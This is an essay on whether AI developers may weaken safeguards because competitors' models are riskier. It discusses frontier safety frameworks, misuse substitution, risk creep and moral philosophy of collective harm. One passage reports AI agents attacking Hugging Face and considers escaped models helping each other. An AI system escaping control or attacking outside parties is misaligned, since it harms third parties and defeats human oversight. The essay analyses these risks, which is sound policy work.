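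Anthropic uses both baselines in the same document. To decide whether a model helps people create new biological or chemical weapons, it compares the model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. That keeps the danger threshold from rising as competitors release better models. The company considers competitors later, when it decides what to do about the danger. This is better than letting a competitor's release remove the danger from the record, although the release can still affect the safeguards.

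OpenAI's April 2025 clause apparently still stands. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the framework containing it as the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. In August, the company promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to develop the framework further, but that announcement dealt with containing its own models and did not address competitors' safeguards.

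### Checking the comparison

A company that cites a competitor's careless release to justify fewer restrictions must first establish that the competitor's model is as dangerous as its own. This is hard, since companies are sometimes unsure about their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. A competitor's published results may come from different tests or exaggerate what its model can do. Bengio and colleagues write that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed before release.

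The company must also establish that the other model's safeguards are weaker. This can be hard because competitors keep some safeguards secret, and two companies can achieve the same protection by different methods. A company under commercial pressure may also prefer to believe its competitors are careless. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of testing each other's models, which suggests competitors can get better information when they cooperate.

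The checks are probably easier when the competitor has released open weights. Anyone can download the model and test it for as long as they like, and evaluators can safely assume that some users will remove its safeguards. But according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, most current evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available.

### Three conditions for misuse

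Even if the two models are equally capable and the competitor's really is less protected, a company that removes its own safeguards may still increase misuse. Williams and colleagues list three conditions that must hold if the total is to stay the same:

| Condition | What must be true | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Misusers know about the competitor's risky model | Questionable |
| Low switching costs | They can move to it with little friction | Questionable |
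| No complementarities | Using both models gives them no extra benefit | Unlikely |

A would-be attacker may not know what the competitor's model can do because nobody has publicised it. He may try only the best-known chatbot and give up if it refuses. If the company behind that chatbot then drops its safeguards, he gets help that he would never have looked for elsewhere. Before that, he was like the Beijing students who had free access to foreign news and did not read it, though he has a stronger motive to look.

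Williams and colleagues think switching costs are probably low in most cases. The main exception is moving from a closed model to an open one, because large models are expensive to run. This exception matters because open models are the obvious substitutes for someone whose account a company has closed.

In the earlier formula, the first two conditions affect s, the share of misusers who switch. The third adds something the formula left out, because the formula only covers people who use either the restricted resource or the substitute, not both. For example, someone could use one model to write code for an attack and another, better at languages, to write the messages that trick the victims.

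Suppose 1,000 misusers would each have a 1% chance of success with either the company's model or its competitor's, and a 1.5% chance with both. All of them know about the competitor's model and can easily use it. If the company keeps its safeguards, about 10 misusers succeed using the competitor's model. If it drops them, about 15 succeed using both. The safeguards therefore prevent about five harms, even though an equally good substitute is available to everyone.

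Williams and colleagues based these verdicts on judgment and did not measure how misusers behave. "Unlikely" also seems too strong for simple misuse. Someone who wants a hundred fake restaurant reviews would gain little from a second model. The verdict is more plausible for a long project involving many kinds of work, such as carrying out a cyberattack or developing a weapon.

The conditions also rely on open and closed models being equally capable, which may not last. Open models now trail the best closed ones by only months, but until they catch up, a company cannot honestly say that an open competitor has made the safeguards on its own model's new abilities useless.

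### Harm to people who aren't looking for it

Someone who is refused help with misuse may go to another company, but people who are harmed by accident don't go looking for a more dangerous model. Someone with chest pains who gets bad advice got it from the chatbot already on their phone. For this kind of harm, the number of people who use each model matters more than whether a worse one exists. Bengio and colleagues reported in early 2026 that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week.

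Suppose company A has 100 million users and no safeguards against bad medical advice, and seriously harms one user in a million each year. Company B has 400 million users and good safeguards, and harms one in ten million. Together they harm 140 people a year, 100 through A and 40 through B. If B removes its safeguards because A has none, the total rises to 500, even though B's model is then no more dangerous than A's, which was already available.

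Some of B's users might leave for A because the safeguards annoy them. If a tenth of them do, A has 140 million users and harms 140 people, while B has 360 million and harms 36. The total of 176 is worse than the 140 harmed if nobody leaves, but far below the 500 harmed if B has no safeguards. B's restraint would become pointless only if practically all its users left. Williams and colleagues give suicide and the mental health problems that some people call "AI psychosis" as further examples of harms likely to grow with the number of users.

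The argument from competitors is also weak when the danger is that a company loses control of its own model. In August 2026 OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks to strengthen its training environments, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. A competitor's poor security would not have helped contain OpenAI's agents. As Williams and colleagues point out, if one model has a 1% chance of escaping control, a second model like it could double the risk. Two escaped models might also help each other.

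When risks are very large, a reckless company can perversely have a smaller marginal risk than a careful one, because other equally reckless companies already make a catastrophe almost certain. Suppose five companies each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is 3.9% with four companies and 4.9% with all five, so the fifth adds about one percentage point. If each company's chance is instead 75%, the first four already make a catastrophe 99.6% likely, and the fifth raises this to 99.9%, adding only 0.3 points.

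All five companies could make the same claim, since the order in which we count them is arbitrary. Each calculation holds the other four companies' conduct fixed, but if all five agreed to stop, nearly all the danger would be gone. The map agencies had the same problem when each published because the others did.

### How standards fall

Williams and colleagues describe two ways these comparisons could lower safety standards across the industry. One is a sudden race. If every company may lower its safeguards when a competitor does, the least responsible company sets the standard for all of them. A single release could then lead several other companies to weaken their safeguards at once, before a government can step in.

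OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer limits this race. A company that keeps this promise can never have the weakest safeguards, so it cannot start another round of cuts. But it could still weaken excellent safeguards until they are barely better than its competitor's. Anthropic's 2025 clause did not require the company to stay more protective than its competitor.

That clause also covered a competitor that was merely on track to pass a threshold soon. This makes some practical sense, since safeguards take time to change, but it also means a company could lower its standards because of something a competitor had not yet done. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warned of this in 2024, describing companies that each behave recklessly partly because they expect their competitors to.

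The other way is slow accumulation, as in the table of five releases. Each company makes a reasonable decision about a small increase, and nobody keeps track of the total. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has called this "risk creep". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts it with how most mature safety-critical industries judge whether a system is acceptable, which is against a fixed baseline. When the baseline shifts, the people who are supposed to notice a rise in absolute risk can miss it.

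In a sudden race, people outside the companies could at least see safeguards disappearing and complain, and OpenAI has promised to announce any such change. Slow accumulation may be harder to stop because no single decision looks bad. There is little direct evidence about either so far, since Williams and colleagues describe what the policies make possible and give no case of a company lowering its safeguards under one of these clauses.

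### The case for looking at competitors

The companies do have a reasonable argument. Safeguards cost money, take time to build and sometimes block honest users. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring of models in training and testing uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. A company that pays for such measures while its competitors don't may lose customers. If misusers really can switch easily to a competitor, the measures make nobody safer, and the company would do better to spend the money on something that does.

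Anthropic makes a broader version of this argument. It says that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened. The argument suits a company that wants to keep developing, but that doesn't make it false. A company without a leading model would probably have less influence over how others build theirs.

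This is a much better argument against stopping altogether than against keeping a particular safeguard. A company that pauses for a year may lose its place in the industry, but one that blocks questions about making pathogens loses very few honest customers. The clauses in the 2025 frameworks were about safeguards, so a company invoking one would need to show that the specific measure was expensive as well as useless. Williams and colleagues also suggest that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff.

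A company that drops a safeguard may lose the public's trust. A court may also be unimpressed if the company recognised a risk and guarded against it, then stopped because a competitor took no precautions. Some courts have held every employer that negligently exposed a worker to asbestos liable, even though precautions by one employer alone would not have saved the worker.

Anthropic's new rules on disclosure are probably more useful than a flat ban on considering competitors. A ban would force a company to pretend a safeguard works when it doesn't. If the company has to publish its comparison, outsiders can check whether the competitor's model is as capable as the company claims and whether misusers would switch. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary on the February rewrite, describes the new risk reports as a way for Anthropic to signal that it considers the risk from the whole industry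 too high. But Anthropic still writes the reports and decides when the rules apply.

### Security and the EU's code

The code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act has separate commitments on safety measures, such as filters on a model's answers, and security measures, which protect the model from theft. According to Williams and colleagues, the security commitment appears to let a company assess its risk relative to open models, but it is less clear whether a company may do the same for safety. One of them, Markus Anderljung, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the code, so their uncertainty is unlikely to come from a careless reading.

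There is good reason to treat security against model theft differently from chatbot filters, because nobody needs to steal a model if they can download an equally good one for free. Anyone skilled enough to steal the weights almost certainly knows about the leading open models and can run them, which is much less likely for ordinary users. Filters on a popular chatbot mostly affect people without those skills, and they also protect people who would never think of looking for another model.

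The allowance makes less sense if the comparison is with another closed model. Google DeepMind's clause refers to "publicly available models" with weaker security, which could include a model that anyone can use through a website but whose weights are secret. A thief would still have to steal those weights. One company's good security therefore still helps prevent theft, unless its competitor's weights are easy to steal.

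An open equivalent makes strong security unnecessary only for the version of the closed model that the company compared with it. A later update may give the closed model a dangerous ability that the open one lacks. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends that developers test again after any material change to a model's training, tools or release. A company that has relaxed its security because of an open competitor has the same reason to repeat the comparison, preferably before it trains the update, since a thief can take the new weights as soon as they exist.

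## Whether "it would happen anyway" is a moral excuse

Few people would excuse a shopkeeper for selling a knife to a man who said he wanted to kill his brother, even if the shop next door sold knives too. Companies make the same excuse when they relax their safeguards because a competitor has weaker ones. They assume that they do no wrong as long as the total harm stays about the same.

A restriction meant only to prevent harm is pointless if it changes no outcome because everyone it stops uses something just as good instead. Whether the people involved are blameless is a separate question, and the answer may differ between someone who lifts the restriction and someone who supplies the resource. For example, when an official repeals a useless ban on selling knives, only the shopkeepers who then sell knives have supplied them.

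### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

The classic discussion is Jonathan Glover's 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". Glover imagines a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that if he refuses, someone else will do it. People defended British arms sales to South Africa in the same way. The excuse seems to permit too much, since it would also cover hired killers and concentration camp guards, whose jobs somebody else will always be willing to do. Glover nevertheless thought that consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, would find it very hard to refute.

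Glover separated it from a similar excuse, that one person's act makes too little difference to matter. He assessed that excuse by distinguishing two kinds of threshold. An election has an absolute threshold. If one candidate has 1,000 votes, the other loses with 999 and wins with 1,001, so an extra vote affects the result only if it creates or breaks a tie. Some harms instead grow in steps too small to notice, and Glover called the point where people start to notice a discrimination threshold. Someone who runs a heater during a power shortage may lengthen everybody's blackout by a hundredth of a second. Nobody can feel that, but the blackout gets longer as more people do it.

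#### The bandits and the beans

Glover used a story about bandits to show that gradual harms add up. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's bowl of 100 beans. Some of the bandits have moral doubts before the second raid, so this time each bandit takes one bean from every bowl.

| | First raid | Second raid |
|---|---|---|
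| Beans each bandit takes | 100 | 100 |
| Beans each villager loses | 100 | 100 |
| Most beans any bandit takes from any one villager | 100 | 1 |

The bandits think they have done no harm, because nobody can tell a lunch of 100 beans from a lunch of 99. But if taking one bean does no harm, then 10,000 such thefts also do no harm, even though a hundred people have lost their lunch. Glover concluded that stealing one bean does a hundredth of the harm of stealing a lunch, an idea he called the principle of divisibility. Each bandit takes 100 beans, so each does one lunch's worth of harm, the same as in the first raid.

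The principle rebuts the excuse of somebody who publishes one of many small facts that together reveal where a person lives, but not the scientist's excuse. If one bandit stays at home and nobody replaces him, every villager keeps a bean. But if a 101st bandit is waiting to replace anyone who drops out, the villagers lose all 10,000 beans even when one bandit stays at home. His refusal then prevents none of the harm, however that harm is divided among the bandits.

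#### Side effects

A common reply to the scientist is to ask what would happen if everybody did the same. Glover drew on the philosopher David Lyons to explain why this achieves little. A fair version of the question has to include the relevant facts, so it becomes what would happen if every scientist took such a job whenever an equally good candidate would otherwise take it. In that case, the research would go ahead as before.

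Glover thought it more promising to look at the decision's other effects. If the scientist refuses, he may find more useful work, while the person who takes the job instead might not have looked for any. If he accepts, he makes weapons research slightly more respectable to colleagues who trust him. If he refuses on principle, he can campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and deliberately works slowly, deceiving his employer every day may make it hard for him to stay honest elsewhere.

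Glover called side effects that reinforce themselves "spirals". When people sell a currency, confidence in it falls, so more people sell. Releasing a dangerous resource could work the same way if each release makes the next seem more normal, even though no single release gives misusers anything new.

These are often good reasons to refuse, but Glover admitted that they don't always apply. An obscure scientist with a large family and almost no chance of other work has little influence on anybody and a lot to lose, so taking the job might be right on balance.

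### Two gunmen

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains a starker case. Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If an act is wrong only when it makes somebody worse off, neither did anything wrong, which is absurd.

Parfit's solution was to judge the acts together. Nefsky's *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* quotes Parfit's principle that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong if it belongs to "a set of acts that together harm other people." For example, two websites might both publish the address of a woman hiding from a violent former husband, who would have found it on either one. Neither site's owner can use the other site as an excuse, because she would have been safe if neither had published it.

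Parfit's principle is a reason to consider restricting both sites, which would protect her. It doesn't justify restricting only one, because taking down one site would not protect her.

The principle needs a limit on who belongs to the group. If the two gunmen and a passing cyclist had all acted differently, the man would have lived, but the cyclist did not help to kill him. Parfit limited the group to the smallest one for which the victim would have escaped harm if all its members had acted differently. This includes both gunmen and excludes the cyclist.

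The limit works badly for gradual harms. In another of Parfit's cases, a thousand torturers each turn a dial by one notch. The victim can't feel the difference one notch makes, but a thousand notches cause agony. If 999 of the torturers had refused, the victim wouldn't have felt the one remaining notch. The smallest group therefore has at most 999 members, and every torturer can claim to be outside it. Nefsky reports that Parfit later accepted that his rules for membership excluded the acts he was trying to condemn.

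### A small chance of a large harm

In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Shelly Kagan argues that consequentialists don't need sets. His main example is a shopper buying a factory-farmed chicken from a butcher, who orders another crate of 25 whenever he has sold 25. The purchase has a 1 in 25 chance of causing an order for 25 more chickens, and otherwise changes nothing. The expected harm, which is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability, is 25 × 1/25, or one chicken's suffering. The result is the same for crates of 50 or 100.

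The same reasoning applies to someone who says that a resource is probably available elsewhere. Suppose a developer is 95% sure that every misuser already has an equally good substitute. If the developer is wrong, releasing the resource will cause 200 harms, so the expected harm is 5% of 200, or 10. The developer may well be right that the release will make no difference, but should still count those 10 expected harms against it.

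Kagan accepts that this answer fails if the shopper knows enough. He imagines a club of chicken eaters phoning the shopper with proof that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken that day. The butcher will order two crates whether or not the shopper buys a chicken, so the purchase does no harm unless it encourages other people to eat chicken. Someone with good evidence that a resource is public, and that misusers do just as well with the public version, is in the same position as that shopper.

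Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, attacks Kagan's answer on more realistic grounds. Shops and suppliers keep spare stock as a buffer and throw some of it away, so a shopper who knows this may be confident that one purchase is very unlikely to change an order. Suppose a supplier orders chickens in lots of 100, but the shopper has good reason to put the chance of affecting an order at 1 in 10,000. The expected harm is then a hundredth of a chicken, and the pleasure of dinner may outweigh it. Public copies can act as a buffer too. If 10,000 copies of a leaked file are already online, they are enough to cause all of the harm, so someone who posts another has not caused a ten-thousandth of it.

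#### Nefsky's reply

Kagan's calculation needs some act that triggers the harm, and in the torture case there doesn't seem to be one. Kagan denies that a case without a triggering act is possible. If someone asks the victim at each setting whether he is in pain, he will answer no at the first and yes at the last. His answer must change at some notch in between, and that notch makes a difference to how he feels.

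In her reply to Kagan, also from 2011, Julia Nefsky denies that there has to be a trigger. The boundary between two outcomes may be vague, just as no single lost hair makes a man bald. *What Is the Point of Helping?* accepts this reply and calls Kagan's approach untenable. Richard Yetter Chappell, who defends consequentialism, disagrees in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013). He thinks people misdescribe such cases. Either many of the acts each do a very small harm or a few of them trigger a large one, and the expected harm is much the same either way.

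According to *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), Nefsky has since expressed a broader doubt about whether the expected-value answer is enough to deal with the problem, because it offers people either a tiny chance of making a difference or a chance of making only a tiny difference.

The dispute about vagueness probably matters less than Budolfson's objection for most of the resources people try to restrict. A stalker, for example, either finds his target's address or doesn't, so there is no long series of imperceptible steps. How much one more copy of the address would help him is an empirical question.

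### George's job offer

Two years before Glover's essay, Bernard Williams described a similar scientist in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George is a chemist in poor health who cannot find work, so his wife has to support the family, and their small children suffer from the strain. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague replies that if George refuses, the job will go to a man with no such scruples, who will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

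If only outcomes count, George should obviously accept. His family would be better off, and the weapons would arrive more slowly. Bernard Williams thought that a theory that makes this obvious has left something out. He argued that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for what others will do if we refuse. George's opposition to these weapons is also one of the commitments central to his life. If he has to abandon it whenever other people's choices mean that doing so would lead to a better outcome, he loses his integrity, in the literal sense that his actions no longer come from his convictions.

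Glover replied to this with another of Bernard Williams's examples. A traveller in South America finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. They offer to free nineteen if he shoots one. Williams claimed only that it isn't obvious the traveller should accept, not that he should refuse. Glover thought that someone who refuses avoids doing wrong himself but lets other people suffer for it. He added that a person can reject a strong moral feeling on reflection without losing his integrity, as when somebody disgusted by animal experiments decides that medicine needs them. He also suspected that people who admire a man for sticking to his principles too easily conclude that he made the right choice.

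This objection is strong when refusing means that nineteen people die. It is much weaker when the outcome is the same either way, because the refusal harms nobody else. A chemist with other job offers who turns down the laboratory, knowing that an equally able rival will replace him, harms neither the public nor his family. Anthropic could make the same defense of its refusal to let the Defense Department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance, even if the department gets what it wants from another supplier.

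An argument from integrity can therefore justify a refusal that achieves nothing else. But it gives George no reason to stop a chemist who sees nothing wrong with the job from taking it. Integrity is also a poor reason for an official to keep a useless ban, because he would be protecting his own conscience by restricting what other people do.

### Taking part

Christopher Kutz reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Complicity* (2000). As Nefsky explains his theory, people act together when each intends to do a part in a shared project. Each is then responsible for what the group does and for the results, whether or not their own part made a difference.

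In one of his examples, your friend ruins a flower bed by spreading a picnic blanket over it while you fetch the drinks from the car. You did nothing wrong, but the picnic was yours too, so you may owe the gardener an apology or some of the cost. By the same reasoning, if a research team publishes data that exposes people, a member who only formatted the files bears some responsibility, even if a colleague could have done the formatting in an hour.

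Nefsky points out that, as the picnic shows, people can be answerable for something without having done wrong. A defender of Kutz can say that the torturers, unlike the picnickers, know that their project will hurt somebody. Nefsky still wonders why joining in should be wrong, and not just embarrassing, if it makes no difference to the victim.

Kutz himself notes that many collective harms involve no shared project. Drivers who warm the climate are not trying to do anything together, and neither are ten agencies that each publish a map without consulting the others. Nefsky suggests extending the theory, since people who share no harmful project can often join a project to prevent the harm. The agencies, for example, could agree to withhold their maps.

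Fairness may give someone a reason to do their share. Glover tested this idea by imagining that eight men offer to push a car uphill when six would be enough. A man who stops pushing is unfair to the others because they have to work harder, whereas a voter who stays at home doesn't make voting harder for anyone else. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), course notes on Glover's essay, objects that unfairness can be bad even if it burdens nobody. If a company stops vetting customers while its competitors continue, it looks unfair even by Glover's stricter test, because it may win business from those still paying for the checks.

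In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Nefsky argues that neither fairness nor participation alone can explain our reasons to act in cases of collective harm. Unless an act could play a significant part in bringing about the outcome, it is unclear why fairness would require it. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, repeats that we must first explain how the act matters to the outcome, and that other moral considerations can then build on that explanation. She proposes that an act can help to bring something about without making a difference to whether it happens. Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, replies that this proposal fails the standards Nefsky sets for other accounts.

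If Nefsky is right about fairness, fairness cannot justify a restriction that plays no part in preventing harm. Similarly, a person who pushes a car can help move it even if it is already moving, but not if its wheels are off the ground.

### The cost of a useless restriction

Suppose a library keeps a chemistry textbook in a locked room, although every bookshop sells it and the lock has never delayed a poisoner. Students have to find a librarian with a key, and some give up. If the librarian explains that he doesn't want to be the one who hands a poisoner the book, he is asking the students to accept these obstacles so that he can stay free of blame.

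The consequentialist's best reply to the views about integrity and complicity is that holding back is pointless if it prevents no harm. The invented restriction described earlier cost 50,000 honest users £2 million in total. If it had averted no harm, no benefit would have offset that loss. In *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), Chappell considers a person who knows for certain that everyone else will cause a collective harm whatever he does. Chappell argues that this person has no reason to hold back, and that the fault lies with the others rather than with a moral theory that lets him join in.

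Chappell adds that it would be a problem for a theory if people who all followed it correctly still brought about a disaster together. The pointlessness argument can lead to this result, as when each of the ten map agencies publishes because the others will. A sensible consequentialist would try to reach an agreement with the others before publishing, and would treat their behaviour as fixed only if that failed. The librarian could do the same only if he were able to persuade every bookshop to stop selling the textbook.

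### Asbestos and two fires

Judges in negligence cases need a working answer to these questions to decide who pays. They usually ask whether the victim would have suffered the harm if the defendant had not been careless. This test fails when there are several causes and each was enough to produce the harm. If two people carelessly start fires that merge and burn down a house, and either fire alone would have destroyed it, both can say that the house would have burned anyway. Under this test, the owner would get nothing, although both people were at fault. Many American courts therefore treat each fire as a cause.

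Williams and colleagues apply this to AI companies using the example of a man who works at five asbestos mines. Exposure at any two is enough to give him mesothelioma, a cancer. He would have escaped it only if at least four of the five had taken precautions, so each mine's operator can say that its own precautions would have made no difference. Some courts would hold all five operators liable. AI companies might face similar claims if several models contributed to harming one person, for instance by helping to make fake sexual images of her.

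The example is simpler than most real asbestos cases. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the best-known English one, nobody could prove which employer's dust had caused the cancer. The House of Lords allowed the workers to recover damages because each employer had materially increased the risk.

The law gives less weight to the excuse that someone else would have done the harm but didn't. A hired killer has no defence if a rival wanted the contract, because the rival killed nobody. But a man who drops a match on a house that has already burned down has not destroyed it. The excuse therefore works best when the harm has already happened. For example, a website that publishes an address after an attacker has used it did not cause that attack, though it may help the next attacker.

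Holding each mine liable also gives all five a reason to take precautions, which together would have kept the worker healthy. Liability can therefore lead to effective precautions even when no single party's precautions would work alone.

### What survives of the argument

If a substitute is complete, none of these views shows that the restriction prevents harm, so the equivalence form still holds as a claim about a single restriction. The views differ on whether the existence of a complete substitute also excuses the person who supplies the resource.

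| View | "It would happen anyway" excuses a supplier if | It does not excuse a supplier who |
|---|---|---|
| Glover | The act adds no harm and has no bad side effects | Adds a small share to a growing harm |
| Parfit | The supply is not part of a set that together does the harm | Provides one of several copies that would each have been enough |
| Kagan | There is good evidence that the substitute is complete | Only thinks this likely, when the possible harm is large |
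| Bernard Williams | Supplying it conflicts with none of the supplier's deep commitments | Has to betray such a commitment |
| Kutz | The supplier acts alone | Knowingly joins a harmful project |
| Negligence law | The harm was complete before the supplier acted | Was one of several careless people who each did enough to cause it |

The same-resource form is a weaker excuse, because the barred group usually wants to do more with the resource than the public does. The newspapers in the PJS case could not claim that their own front-page coverage would have happened anyway, and police officers cannot claim this about an arrest that results from a genealogy search.
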